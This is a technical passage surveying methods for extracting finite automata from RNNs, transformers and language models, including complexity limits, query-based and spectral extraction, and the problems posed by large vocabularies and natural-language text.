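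The actual proof carries out the third step by encoding the run of a Turing machine as a tiling puzzle. The shortest string that the transformer accepts has at least 2^(2^N) rows. If an automaton accepts at least one string, the shortest one has fewer symbols than the automaton has states, because the shortest path to an accepting state never visits a state twice. An automaton for the transformer's language therefore needs more than 2^(2^N) states. For N = 7 this bound is 2¹²⁸, the same figure as for the RNN with 16 coordinates, and adding one to N squares it. A fixed-precision RNN for the same language would need at least 2^N bits in its hidden state, so it would be exponentially larger than the transformer.

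Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that the gap is never worse than doubly exponential. Any hard-attention transformer of this kind can be translated into a formula of temporal logic, which describes the order of events in a string, and the formula is at most exponentially larger than the transformer. Converting the formula into an automaton adds at most one more exponential. The standard conversion produces a non-deterministic automaton, which may have several next states for the same symbol, so an equivalent DFA could be larger still.

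The same construction makes these transformers hard to check directly. The emptiness problem is to decide whether a transformer accepts any string, and the equivalence problem is to decide whether two transformers accept the same strings. Both are EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that they are among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for them takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. For DFAs, both problems take polynomial time. If "accept" means that a model does something forbidden, an auditor wants to establish that the model accepts no string.

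Sometimes no small exact automaton exists, so no extraction method can always return one. Even when one does exist, confirming that it is correct can be infeasible. Checking whether a transformer is equivalent to the one-state DFA that rejects every string is the same as checking whether the transformer accepts nothing, which is EXPSPACE-complete.

This does not mean extraction must fail on trained networks, because Bergsträßer and colleagues built their transformers by hand. They leave open whether training ever produces such compact transformers, and how compact soft-attention transformers can be. Emptiness is easier to decide if every head looks only at earlier positions and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost, although the known upper bound is still nondeterministic exponential time. This restricted hard attention has about the same expressive power as the soft attention that Li and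 Cotterell studied.

The theorem is also about exact automata, and an approximate one may be enough. For N = 7, the shortest string the transformer accepts has more than 10³⁸ symbols, so a DFA that rejects everything is right about every string anyone could type. The lookup task is a more realistic obstacle, because strings of 52 symbols are enough to reach almost any combination of letters and digits, and researchers use tasks like this to study how language models pick up patterns from a prompt.

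### What transformers learn

Training may not find a transformer that recognises a language even if one exists. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) constructs soft-attention transformers that recognise Parity for strings of every length. As the strings get longer, however, the probability these transformers give the correct answer stays above one half but approaches it, so their cross-entropy approaches 1 bit, the same as random guessing.

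Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. On Parity, the best of 15 runs reached an accuracy of 52.1%, while an LSTM, a common type of RNN, scored 100% in every run. On each of the five languages that transformers can recognise according to their theorem, at least one run was perfect. On the languages outside that class, no run was perfect, although the best reached 90% on one of them. The theorem therefore predicted well which languages these small models would learn.

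*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relates the difficulty of Parity to sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For Parity, this is every bit. Earlier work cited in the paper shows that a transformer can represent such a function on long inputs only with weights so finely tuned that a small change to them greatly increases the error. Training rarely produces such weights.

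Theorems about strings of unlimited length can also understate what deep transformers can do on inputs of limited length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) shows that for any DFA and any maximum length n, some transformer with depth and width proportional to log n gives the same answers as the DFA on inputs of up to n tokens. The transformer treats each symbol as a rule for moving between states. It combines these rules in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 18 rounds for 256,000 tokens. But Brösamle and Eckstein point out that transformers are hard to train on such tasks, so this result overstates what transformers learn.

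*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* tests models at four levels of difficulty, on sequences of up to 64,000 updates. Transformers trained directly on the tasks failed to generalise to longer sequences even at the easiest level, which corresponds to Li and Cotterell's class. Models with recurrent layers generalised fully on the three easiest levels, which go up to the soluble languages. Frontier models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well on the two easier levels, which stay within the star-free languages, but their accuracy on the two harder levels fell as the sequences got longer, to near zero on the hardest problems.

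An auditor therefore cannot assume that a network trained on Parity has learned the two-state DFA. On long strings it computes a different function, which a faithful automaton would have to capture.

### Chain of thought

A model that uses chain of thought writes intermediate tokens before its answer and reads them back, so its own output serves as memory. For Parity, it can write the running parity after each bit, so on the input 1101 it would write odd, even, even, odd. Each step needs only the previous result and one new bit, so the model never has to combine the whole string at once.

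Amiri and colleagues prove that a hard-attention transformer's chain of thought for Parity must grow in proportion to the length of the input, so it can be shortened by at most a constant factor. The same holds for every regular language that hard attention cannot recognise directly. When they trained transformers on Parity with strings of up to 500 bits, the models succeeded if the chain of thought included at least roughly one in every three running parities.

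*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys how the class of computations transformers can perform grows with the number of intermediate tokens. The results below allow the number of bits to grow logarithmically with the length.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What the transformer can recognise |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only languages in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can recognise if their gates can take majority votes |
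| Polynomial in n | Exactly the languages that an ordinary algorithm can recognise in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Every language that a Turing machine can recognise |

The polynomial-time result uses averaging hard attention. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that soft attention can also simulate any Turing machine by counting symbols. For arbitrary inputs, their construction needs relative position encodings. They also proved that an idealised learning procedure, given training strings up to some sufficient length, would find a transformer that works at every length. However, the simulation is extremely slow because the number of tokens grows exponentially with the machine's running time.

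Brösamle and Eckstein avoid this slowdown by letting the transformer's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the running time. Their transformers write a number of tokens proportional to the running time plus the input length, and they calculate that a common 16-bit number format would be precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. If the model can periodically replace what it has written with a summary, its size depends on how much memory the computation uses rather than on how long it runs. In their experiments, small models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard Sudokus, while models of the same size with an ordinary chain of thought failed once the context became too long. Larger models handled long contexts better, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

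Chain of thought adds no such power if the model's next-token rule is a finite automaton. After reading the input, the automaton is in one of finitely many states, and that state determines the probabilities of everything the model writes next. The answer therefore depends on the input only through that state, however long the model reasons. This applies to Li and Cotterell's fixed-precision language models without position encodings, which cannot solve Parity even with chain of thought. The stronger results all rely on position information, or on precision or model size that grows with length.

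For a model with this extra power, an auditor may find no finite automaton that maps inputs to final answers. In the idealised case with unlimited tokens, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given input will ever lead to a forbidden answer, because that would solve the halting problem. Real models have a limited context, which makes the question decidable in principle, but the automaton can be far too large to build. An auditor could try to approximate how the model chooses each next token, treating the intermediate tokens as part of the string, but small errors in that automaton could build up over a long chain of thought and change the answer.

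## Extracting automata from transformers trained on formal languages

The white-box methods described earlier divide an RNN's space of hidden vectors into regions. A transformer passes no such vector from one token to the next, so researchers must first decide what to divide. They have tried two solutions, both on networks trained to recognise small regular languages.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) train an RNN to imitate the transformer and then apply the 2018 method of Weiss and colleagues to the RNN. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that the resulting DFA describes the RNN rather than the transformer. Errors can therefore enter an audit twice. If the RNN differs from the transformer on 2% of test strings and the DFA differs from the RNN on 1%, the DFA may differ from the transformer on up to 3%. Comparing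 the DFA directly with the transformer would measure the total error. But the search for counterexamples explores the RNN's hidden states, so it can miss mistakes that only the transformer makes.

Adriaensen and Maene instead divide the space of the transformer's own activations just before the output layer. The output layer applies one linear step and a softmax to these activations, as an RNN's does to its hidden state. They argue that a transformer that recognises a regular language must work out which automaton state each string leads to, even though it processes the whole string at once instead of symbol by symbol.

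The analogy between a transformer's final activations and an RNN's hidden state is weaker for future outputs. If two prefixes give an RNN the same hidden state, it produces the same outputs for any shared continuation. A transformer's final activations need to contain only what the current output requires, because the model can attend to all the earlier tokens again at the next step. Two prefixes can therefore have identical final activations and still lead to different outputs after the same next symbol.

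### Results on seven small languages

The method extracts Moore machines, which are DFAs whose states can carry any label from a finite set, not just "accept" or "reject". It can therefore handle networks trained on different tasks, such as predicting whether a string is in the language, which symbols can come next, or which state of the target machine the string leads to. L* needs little change, since its table entries become labels.

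Adriaensen and Maene used the third task in their main experiment. For each language, they trained three transformers with one layer, four attention heads and activation vectors of 16 numbers. The training strings had 32 symbols and the test strings had 100. The table shows averages over the three runs for the last ten positions of the test strings. In the grid languages, the two symbols move a walker left or right along a row of squares, and the walker stays in place if a move would take it past either end.

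| Language | Network's accuracy | Agreement between machine and network | Runs that recovered the target machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of 1s only | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 |
| Strings starting with 1 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 2 of 3 |
| Grid with two squares | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid with three squares | 0.950 | 0.950 | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced brackets, depth 1 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced brackets, depth 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 |
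| Parity | 0.458 | 0.496 | 2 of 3 |

For five of the seven languages, every run recovered the target machine in at most 0.3 seconds. This is good evidence that the method can find a small machine when the network has learned one. But the test was favourable, because it used networks trained to output the state itself, which an auditor will rarely encounter.

The Parity results show how the method can mislead. The networks made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end of the test strings they did no better than guessing. Yet two of the three extractions returned the correct two-state machine within a quarter of a second, because the search had checked only short strings. An auditor who relied on those machines would have wrongly concluded that the networks had learned Parity. The third extraction reached the 30-second limit and returned a large machine, which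 matched its network slightly better than the target machine did.

The choice of test positions can also hide errors. On brackets of depth 2, the networks scored 1.000 on the last ten positions but made their first mistake after about 45 symbols on average. The accuracy score missed these mistakes because they came in the middle of the strings. An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (2024), traced some failures to saturated attention, which made the network misread the tokens that determine the state.

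### Networks that never learn to reject

Adriaensen and Maene also trained networks on valid strings only, as developers do with language models. The network for strings of 1s scored 0 on the test because its training data contained no 0s, so it did not learn that a single 0 makes a string permanently invalid. The extracted machine agreed with the network at every position, and its lack of a reject state revealed this flaw. The same happened with strings that start with 1, where the network scored 0.417 and the machine matched it perfectly. For brackets of depth 2, all three extractions timed out, and the machines agreed with the networks only 62% of the time.

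The grid languages and Parity did not have this problem. Any string can be the beginning of a valid string in those languages, so the training data covered every state.

Sequence accuracy, a common score for networks that predict which symbols may come next, can miss a lost reject state. It counts a string as accepted if the network predicts that every symbol is valid and that the string may stop at the end. Take the language of strings that repeat 01. After the invalid beginning 1, a correct network rules out every continuation, but a network without a reject state might carry on as if the 1 had not occurred and allow a 0. Both networks reject any string that begins with 1 at its first symbol, and sequence accuracy ignores their later predictions, so both can score 100%. But they would behave differently if a user typed the invalid beginning and asked for a continuation.

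An extraction method can have the same blind spot if it assumes that the network rejects certain strings. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) studied a method that extracts grammars for nested structures, such as brackets of any depth. The method records every string with unmatched brackets as rejected without querying the network. On a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets, it returned exactly the right grammar. When da Silva and Yovine changed the method to query the network on unmatched strings as well, the network accepted 9,535 of 12,001. About half had too many closing brackets and the rest had too many opening ones.

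The learner explores further wherever it finds errors, so these strings are not a random sample, and the network may not accept 79% of all unmatched strings. But even one unmatched string that the network accepts shows that the extracted grammar does not describe the network. The grammar correctly described only how the network treats well-formed input.

### Labels for the next symbol

The experiments so far used classifiers. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) extracts DFAs from transformers that generate text. Each DFA describes the model's support, the set of strings that the model can produce under a given sampling rule. If the rule allows every token with positive probability, the support normally contains every string. But developers often use rules that exclude unlikely tokens. The min-p rule, for example, drops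 any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. The model then cannot produce some strings, and a DFA can separate these from the strings it can produce.

A model generates only strings in its support, so a learner that samples from it sees no negative examples, and valid strings alone are not enough to identify a language. For example, if the support contains exactly the strings of 1s, every sample also fits a DFA that accepts all binary strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore label every prefix of a sampled string with whether the string may stop there and which symbols may come next. For the strings of 1s, the labels show that 0 can never come next, which eliminates the larger language. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that for any two different minimal DFAs, some valid string has different labels under each, so the labels always contain enough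 information to identify the right DFA.

Finding that DFA from random samples can still take too much computation. The proof takes any DFA A that reads strings of N bits and builds a slightly larger DFA that reads one more bit, accepting if A accepts the first N bits or the extra bit is 1. Any string of up to N bits can be extended to an accepted one by ending it with a 1, so the labels give no information about A until all N bits have been read. A 0 can then come next exactly when A accepts those N bits. Predicting this label is as hard as learning A from ordinary accept-or-reject examples, and Kearns and Valiant had shown that an efficient method for that would break RSA encryption. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) withdraws an earlier workshop claim that efficient learning was possible.

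Letting the learner choose its strings helps in some cases. With next-symbol labels, finding the 40-bit password described earlier takes at most 41 queries, because the labels after each correct prefix reveal the next bit. But if the language consists of all strings that end in a secret sequence, any prefix can be completed, so the labels never rule out a next symbol and the number of queries is again exponential in the length of the secret.

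### Asking the model to continue a string

Language models can do something that makes the problem easier, which is to continue a given prefix. Bhattamishra and colleagues call such a request a generative query and use it in an extension of L* named L\*nsp:

1. Sample a set of strings from the model and record their labels.
2. Build a DFA from membership queries, as L* does.
3. Find a label on which the DFA and the sample disagree, and turn it into a string that either the DFA or the model accepts and the other rejects.
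4. Use that string to add a state. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the DFA matches every label in the sample.

Step 3 uses the generative query. Suppose the model allows the symbol b after some prefix and the DFA does not. The learner gives the model the prefix followed by b and lets it finish the string, which yields a string that the model can produce and the DFA rejects. If instead the DFA allows b and the model does not, the learner uses the DFA to find an accepted ending. If the two disagree about whether the string can end after a prefix, the prefix itself is the string the learner needs.

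The method has a PAC guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the DFA gets every label right on all but a fraction ε of the strings the model generates. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the longest generated string. The guarantee assumes the support is a regular language. It also applies only to the model's own distribution, so it does not cover an unusual prefix that a user types.

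Such a guarantee can require a large sample. A standard bound on the sample size is (ln K + ln(1/δ))/ε, where K is the number of possible DFAs. With 86 states, 8 symbols, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 313,000 strings. Extracting a DFA from a smaller sample and then testing it on fresh strings would require much less data, since 300 test strings without a disagreement give the same assurance.

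### Tests on 11 languages

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on 11 regular languages: six of the Tomita grammars, Parity, and four languages of balanced brackets with limited depth. The languages' DFAs have 2 to 86 states. They repeated each extraction ten times with samples of 1 to 1,000 strings. For well-trained models of the Tomita grammars, L\*nsp often recovered the target in under a second. For the largest bracket language, which has four types of bracket and a maximum depth of three, it recovered 37 of the 86 states on average from 10 strings, and nearly all of them from 100.

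Ordinary L* could not recover three of the bracket languages even from 1,000 strings. It received samples drawn without the cut-off, so that some would fall outside the support, but about 99.5% were still valid.

When a model was imperfectly trained, the extracted DFA had more states than the target. Each state reflects a real difference in the model's behaviour, so the extra states meant the model had not learned the language exactly. Bhattamishra and colleagues then searched for strings on which the extracted and target DFAs disagreed. In the Parity experiment, 1,000 strings generated by the model were all correct, but extraction using their labels produced a 26-state DFA within 10 seconds. Searching for another 16 seconds produced 1,000 suspected errors, and checking them against the model confirmed 987. For example, the model's support wrongly included 00100000000010, which has an even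 number of 1s, and left out 0010000000000, which has an odd number.

Other models had similar faults. One trained on two types of bracket could end a string with an extra closing bracket, and one trained on three types could leave a bracket open. Longer training removed the errors for every language except Parity.

This is one of the more useful results for an auditor, because the DFA revealed errors that sampling had missed. But finding them depended on the sample. With 100 strings, all ten Parity extractions returned the correct two-state DFA and gave no sign of a problem. With 1,000 strings, seven of the ten found a disagreement. The method also needed the target DFA to identify the errors, and an auditor has one only if someone can write down exactly what the model should produce.

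### Prompted language models

The same researchers applied L\*nsp to two of Meta's language models that read text byte by byte, one with 1 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion. They described a language in the prompt, gave examples, and restricted the output to two symbols and a newline that ended the string. Each extraction used 100 strings, and the test used 1,000 new ones. A string counted as correct only if the DFA predicted all of its labels. The last column shows how well the DFA of the requested language predicted the larger model's labels.

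| Requested language | States, 1B model | Correct, 1B model | States, 7B model | Correct, 7B model | Requested DFA, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 repeated | 10 | 100.0% | 3 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| No 000 | 7 | 99.5% | 35 | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| 0s, 1s, 0s, 1s | 61 | 99.8% | 128 | 96.4% | 76.6% |
| Parity | 31 | 99.2% | 39 | 98.1% | 2.7% |
| Brackets to depth 4 | 53 | 94.0% | 99 | 97.8% | 73.3% |

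The extracted DFAs were faithful to the models, but the models mostly did not follow the requested language exactly. Comparing the two extracted DFAs also revealed differences between the models. On the bracket language, the smaller model sometimes left one or two brackets open or nested them more than four levels deep. On the language in the third row, the larger model tended instead to exclude valid strings such as 00000.

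The result can depend heavily on the sampling rule. The researchers used top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. The DFA for the smaller model on repeated 10s pointed to two errors with p = 0.9 and more than 500 with p = 0.95. A verdict on the support therefore applies only to the setting the auditor tested.

Accuracy was lower on long strings. Most of the bracket strings in the samples had fewer than 20 symbols, but the DFAs also predicted errors on some longer strings. For the larger model, 85% of the predicted bracket errors were real, compared with over 96% for the other languages where it made errors.

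With two types of bracket, fewer than 30% of the larger model's strings were valid, and L\*nsp reached more than 1,000 states without finding a DFA that fitted the sample. A partial DFA with about 384 states got 64% of test strings right. The researchers saw the same pattern in their own poorly trained transformers, whose supports seemed to need thousands of states. The method identified about 1,000 states and sometimes had not finished after a day.

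The slowest step takes time proportional to the product of the number of states, the number of test suffixes and the size of the alphabet, so it is 25,000 times slower with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens than with a binary alphabet. Most large language models can also represent the same word as several different token sequences. A DFA over tokens might reject one tokenization of a forbidden word and accept another, so an auditor would have to check them all.

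### A spectral method for one-layer transformers

Agarwal and colleagues take a different approach and aim for a WFA that approximates a transformer's numerical outputs. Their rewriting of the attention layer as an RNN, mentioned earlier, uses the fact that a weighted average can be updated one item at a time. For a query q, the RNN stores the logarithm of the total weight so far, g, and the average so far, f:

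gᵢ = log( exp(gᵢ₋₁) + exp(q·kᵢ) )

fᵢ = s · vᵢ + (1 − s) · fᵢ₋₁, where s = exp(q·kᵢ − gᵢ)

After the last token, f is the output of the attention layer. Agarwal and colleagues then divide f by the total weight, which normalises it a second time. With two tokens of equal weight 1 and values 1 and 3, the recurrence correctly gives 2, but the extra division changes it to 1. Leaving out the division fixes this.

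A more serious limitation is that the recurrence works only for a fixed query. The query comes from the current token, so it changes at every step, which makes the stored average wrong. Their transformer has one layer and no information about position, so its query depends only on the current token, and an RNN could keep a separate average for each token in the vocabulary. This solution doesn't work for a deeper transformer, where the query depends on the whole context.

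The model is also much simpler than a real language model. Without position information, swapping any two earlier tokens doesn't change the output of one layer of attention. Even so, the model may have no exact WFA. Suppose that b has value 1, a has value 0 and all tokens get equal attention weight. The output for b followed by n a's is then 1/(n + 1). The corresponding part of the Hankel matrix has entries 1/(i + j + 1) and infinite rank, so a WFA can approximate this function on short strings but cannot compute it for every length.

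The extraction step does not need the RNN, because the transformer can supply the outputs directly. The main obstacle is the size of the table, which has about |Σ|^(2θ) entries if it covers all prefixes and suffixes of up to θ symbols. That is about 4 million entries for a binary alphabet with θ = 10, and about 6 × 10¹⁸ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with θ = 2.

Agarwal and colleagues bound the WFA's error on each string by the error in the low-rank table times a constant. The constant depends on θ, the alphabet and the number of states, but not on the singular values. This looks too optimistic, since small singular values make spectral extraction sensitive to errors. A per-string bound is also weak for a large vocabulary. Over the 2.5 billion strings of two tokens, an error of one in a billion on each would add up to 2.5, more than 2, the largest possible L1 distance between two distributions.

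The statistical test meant to certify the WFA is also flawed as stated. Agarwal and colleagues state that it accepts, with high probability, if the L1 distance between the model and the WFA is below ε, and rejects if the distance is above ε. No test with a fixed number of samples can do this, because two models with distances just below and just above ε can be too similar to tell apart from their samples. A workable test needs a gap, for instance accepting below ε/3 and rejecting above ε, with no guarantee in between. The procedure does use a standard test with such a gap, but the guarantee in the theorem is stronger than the one that test provides.

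The test ignores strings beyond a cut-off length, and the formula for this length is wrong for models that tend to produce long strings. For example, suppose a one-state automaton stops with probability 0.01 at each step. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives a cut-off of one symbol. According to the paper's lemma, the probability of longer strings should be below 3.4%, but the actual probability is 98%. The correct cut-off would be about 340 symbols.

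These faults in the test seem repairable, but repairing them would not make it practical. The number of samples it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of strings up to the cut-off length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a cut-off of ten would require roughly 10⁴⁵ samples. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such demands kept them from trying the method on a real transformer.

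## Why extraction breaks down on natural language

Extraction has worked best on networks that have a small alphabet and have learned a small automaton. A model of ordinary text has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and nobody knows of a small automaton that produces English. Researchers have still developed methods for text, at first mostly for RNN classifiers and more recently for large language models. The resulting automata are useful for some purposes but much less faithful than the best ones extracted from networks trained on formal languages.

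### Large vocabularies and unobserved transitions

A DFA or PDFA needs a next state for every pair of state and token. With 1,000 states and 50,000 tokens, the transition table has 50 million entries. A WFA with the same number of states and tokens has a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix for each token, so it can have 50 billion weights.

A query-based learner that follows every token from every state must run the network at least once for each of the 50 million entries. Weiss and colleagues' 2019 method reduces this work by ignoring unlikely tokens. But Zhang, Du and colleagues report in *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) that they could not run that method on two text classifiers with vocabularies of about 17,000 and 25,000 words.

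The alternative is to watch the network process a dataset and record which transitions occur, but most pairs of state and word never come up. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, call this problem transition sparsity. They estimate its extent with Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank in the frequency list. If a dataset has N words in total and m distinct ones, the word halfway down the list occurs about

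2N / (m ln m)

times. Their dataset of news headlines has 205,927 words in total and 20,317 distinct ones, so about half of the distinct words occur no more than twice. The automaton they extracted has 40 states, which makes 812,680 pairs of state and word. The headlines could cover only a quarter of these pairs even if no pair occurred twice. With 1,000 states and 50,000 tokens, the halfway word would need at least 1,000 occurrences to appear once in every state, which takes about 270 million words of text.

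Someone who can query the network can test transitions missing from the dataset by taking a prefix that leads to a given state, adding the missing word and seeing which state the network reaches. Filling every gap in the headline automaton this way would take fewer than a million runs. But each run tests only one prefix, and other prefixes in the same cluster may lead to a different state.

### Distant context and the lack of a target

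The next word can depend on something mentioned pages earlier, and an automaton can carry that information only in its state. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, prove a limit for hidden Markov models (HMMs). It concerns the mutual information between the text so far and the text to come, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

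I(text so far; text to come) ≤ log₂(number of hidden states) bits

The same argument covers PDFAs. A PDFA with 4,096 states can store at most 12 bits of information about the preceding text, and one with 32,768 states can store at most 15. Identifying one token out of 50,000 equally likely ones takes 15.6 bits, so neither model could reliably store a single random token. Each additional bit requires twice as many states.

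In practice, an HMM may use even less of the context than this limit allows. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained one to imitate the language model GPT-2 Large and gave it the text "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changed its predictions for the next word, although "season" and "game" make sense only with "coach".

Text also has no small automaton for the extractor to find. On a language such as Parity, a successful extraction reaches the right DFA, and adding more states brings no improvement. On text, more states usually reduce the error a little, and the extractor stops when memory or time runs out. An auditor also has no reference automaton like the ones Bhattamishra and colleagues used to locate errors in their transformers.

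### Automata from text classifiers

The decision-guided method of Zhang and colleagues builds a WFA from an RNN classifier in four steps.

1. Run the network on the training texts and record its hidden state after each word.
2. Group the hidden states into clusters. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton.
3. For each word, count how often it moves the network from one cluster to another, and convert the counts into probabilities.
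4. Give each state a distribution over labels, according to how often the network favours each label in that cluster.

The method sets the number of clusters by counting the different patterns in the network's predictions. After each word, it records the network's top k labels in order and which of t equal intervals each label's probability falls into. For a classifier that sorts headlines into seven topics, the researchers used the top two labels and a single interval. This allows 7 × 6 = 42 patterns, and their automaton has 42 states.

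If a word never occurred in some state, the method uses the transitions of the most similar word that did occur there. It measures similarity by the distance between word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in the network. This works well for pairs such as "good" and "great", but opposites such as "good" and "bad" can also have vectors that are close together.

The automaton can make a decision easy to follow. After the first two words of the headline "recipes for health roasted leeks", 89% of the automaton's weight is on a state whose most likely topics are US news and business. The word "health" then moves 44% of the weight to a state that gives the health topic a probability of 0.94, and 54% to a state that gives it a probability of 0.25. Together, these two states give the health topic a probability of about 0.55.

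On 8,000 test headlines, the automaton gave the same label as the network 77% of the time. When the researchers instead spread each missing transition evenly over all states, agreement fell to 50%. For a second network, which classified Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, the figures were 86% and 77%. Clustering the network's outputs instead of its hidden states, which makes the method black-box, reduced agreement by only two or three percentage points.

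On RNNs trained on ten SPiCe datasets, the method matched the network's top prediction 75% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the 2019 method of Weiss and colleagues. Defining each state by the current cluster and the previous one raised the method's average to 83%. These datasets have at most 60 symbols, so they provide little evidence of how the method performs on large vocabularies.

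Wei and colleagues cluster the network's outputs and fill the gaps differently. Let T(k, j) be the number of times a word moved the network from cluster k to cluster j, and let d(i, k) be the distance between the average outputs of clusters i and k. If the word never occurred in state i, its transition probabilities from that state are

E(i, j) = β · [ Σₖ e^(−d(i,k)) T(k, j) ] / [ Σₗ Σₖ e^(−d(i,k)) T(k, l) ] + (1 − β) · [1 if i = j, otherwise 0]

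The automaton thus copies what the word does in similar states with probability β and stays where it is with probability 1 − β. For example, suppose a word led from state 1 back to state 1 once and to state 2 three times, and from state 2 to state 1 once and back to state 2 once. The word never occurred in state 3, which is closer to state 1 than to state 2, so state 1 gets twice the weight of state 2. The weighted counts are then 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 for state 1 and 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 for state 2. With β = 0.5, the word leads from state 3 to state 1 with probability 0.5 × 3/10 = 0.15, to state 2 with probability 0.5 × 7/10 = 0.35, and back to state 3 with probability 0.5.

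They then replace every matrix E with αI + (1 − α)E, where I is the identity matrix, to preserve some context by keeping the automaton in its current state a little more often. They prove that the decision made s words earlier contributes a share (1 − α)αˢ to the current state. With α = 0.4, their setting for headlines, this share is only 0.6% after five words. The adjustment therefore smooths the automaton's path but cannot provide long-range memory.

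Finally, they enlarged the dataset by replacing some words with synonyms or with a marker for unknown words. The table shows how often the automaton and the network chose the same label. The automata had 40 states for headlines and 20 for comments, not counting the start state.

| Method | Headlines, seven labels | Comments, two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Missing transitions set to zero | 26% | 57% |
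| Missing transitions spread evenly | 60% | 86% |
| Missing transitions copied from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| Copied, with context adjustment | 82% | 92% |
| Copied, with context adjustment and enlarged dataset | 84% | 94% |

Most of the improvement came from filling in missing transitions, so transition sparsity was the main obstacle for these classifiers. The context adjustment adds little memory, and one or two words are often enough to identify a topic or an insult, so the adjustment's small effect does not show that context matters little in text.

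Even 94% agreement is low for an audit. The comment classifier misclassified roughly 1,000 of its 10,000 test comments, and the best automaton disagreed with it on about 600. For headlines, the network's error rate was 19% and the automaton disagreed with it 16% of the time. An auditor who studied the automaton to learn about the network's mistakes would often be looking at mistakes in the extraction.

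Clustering by output is also open to Kolen's objection. The network may give "you are" and "you are not" similar toxicity scores, so clustering may merge them into one state, even though an insult means something different after each. These automata can also be large even with few states. Forty states and 20,317 words require about 32 million matrix entries, most of which come from the formula rather than from observed behaviour.

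An automaton of this quality can still suggest inputs to test. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, uses each word's transition matrix as a new word vector. It uses these vectors to estimate how much each word influences the network's decisions and to generate adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the network fail. Mistakes in the automaton do less harm when generating these examples, because running the network on a suggested input shows whether the attack works.

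### Weighted automata from neural language models

A classifier chooses among a few labels, but a language model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary at every step. Suresh and colleagues approximate such a model in two stages. They first choose the automaton's structure, meaning its states and transitions, and then find the weights that minimise the KL divergence from the network. For a plain deterministic automaton, the best probability of word x in state q is a ratio of counts:

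W(q, x) = C(q, x) / Σᵧ C(q, y)

Here C(q, x) is the expected number of times that the network produces x while the automaton is in state q. The estimate comes from sampling sentences from the network and adding up its full next-word distribution at every step, so a rare word contributes to the counts even if it never appears in a sample.

They used trigrams for the structure, so a state usually records the last two words. Their vocabulary of about 32,000 words allows 33 trillion three-word sequences, but the automaton stores only 2 million sequences of up to three words. If a two-word state has no transition for the next word, the automaton falls back to a state that records only the last word, and then to one that records no words. These fallbacks avoid a separate entry for every unobserved pair, but they make the best weights harder to compute.

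The network was an LSTM with two layers of 1,024 units, trained on 132 million words of broadcast news. The table gives perplexities on a test set of 20 million words.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 60.5 |
| Trigram automaton trained directly on the news text | 144.4 |
| Best automaton extracted from the LSTM | 140.8 |
| Lower limit for any automaton with the same structure | 121.1 |
| Automaton extracted from the LSTM, with 11 million sequences chosen from the test text | 81 |

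The extracted automaton was only slightly better than one trained without the LSTM. Better weights could not have closed the gap with the LSTM, because no automaton with this structure can score below 121.1. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the structure causes most of the shortfall. An automaton whose structure was built from the test text scored 81, which supports their conclusion, but that text would not be available in practice.

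The automaton's perplexity is 2.3 times higher than the LSTM's, and the difference multiplies with every word. On 20 words of test text, the automaton typically assigns a probability about 20 million times lower than the LSTM does. This gap doesn't rule out the intended use, predicting words on phone keyboards. A keyboard needs a fast and compact model, so the extracted automaton only has to be better than other models of that size.

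### Hidden Markov models distilled from large language models

The largest finite-state surrogates of language models come from research on controlled generation, which makes a model's output satisfy a condition such as containing certain keywords. A language model predicts one token at a time, so finding the probability that the finished text will meet the condition would require considering every possible continuation. A hidden Markov model (HMM) can compute this probability exactly, so researchers distill the language model into an HMM, training the HMM to imitate it.

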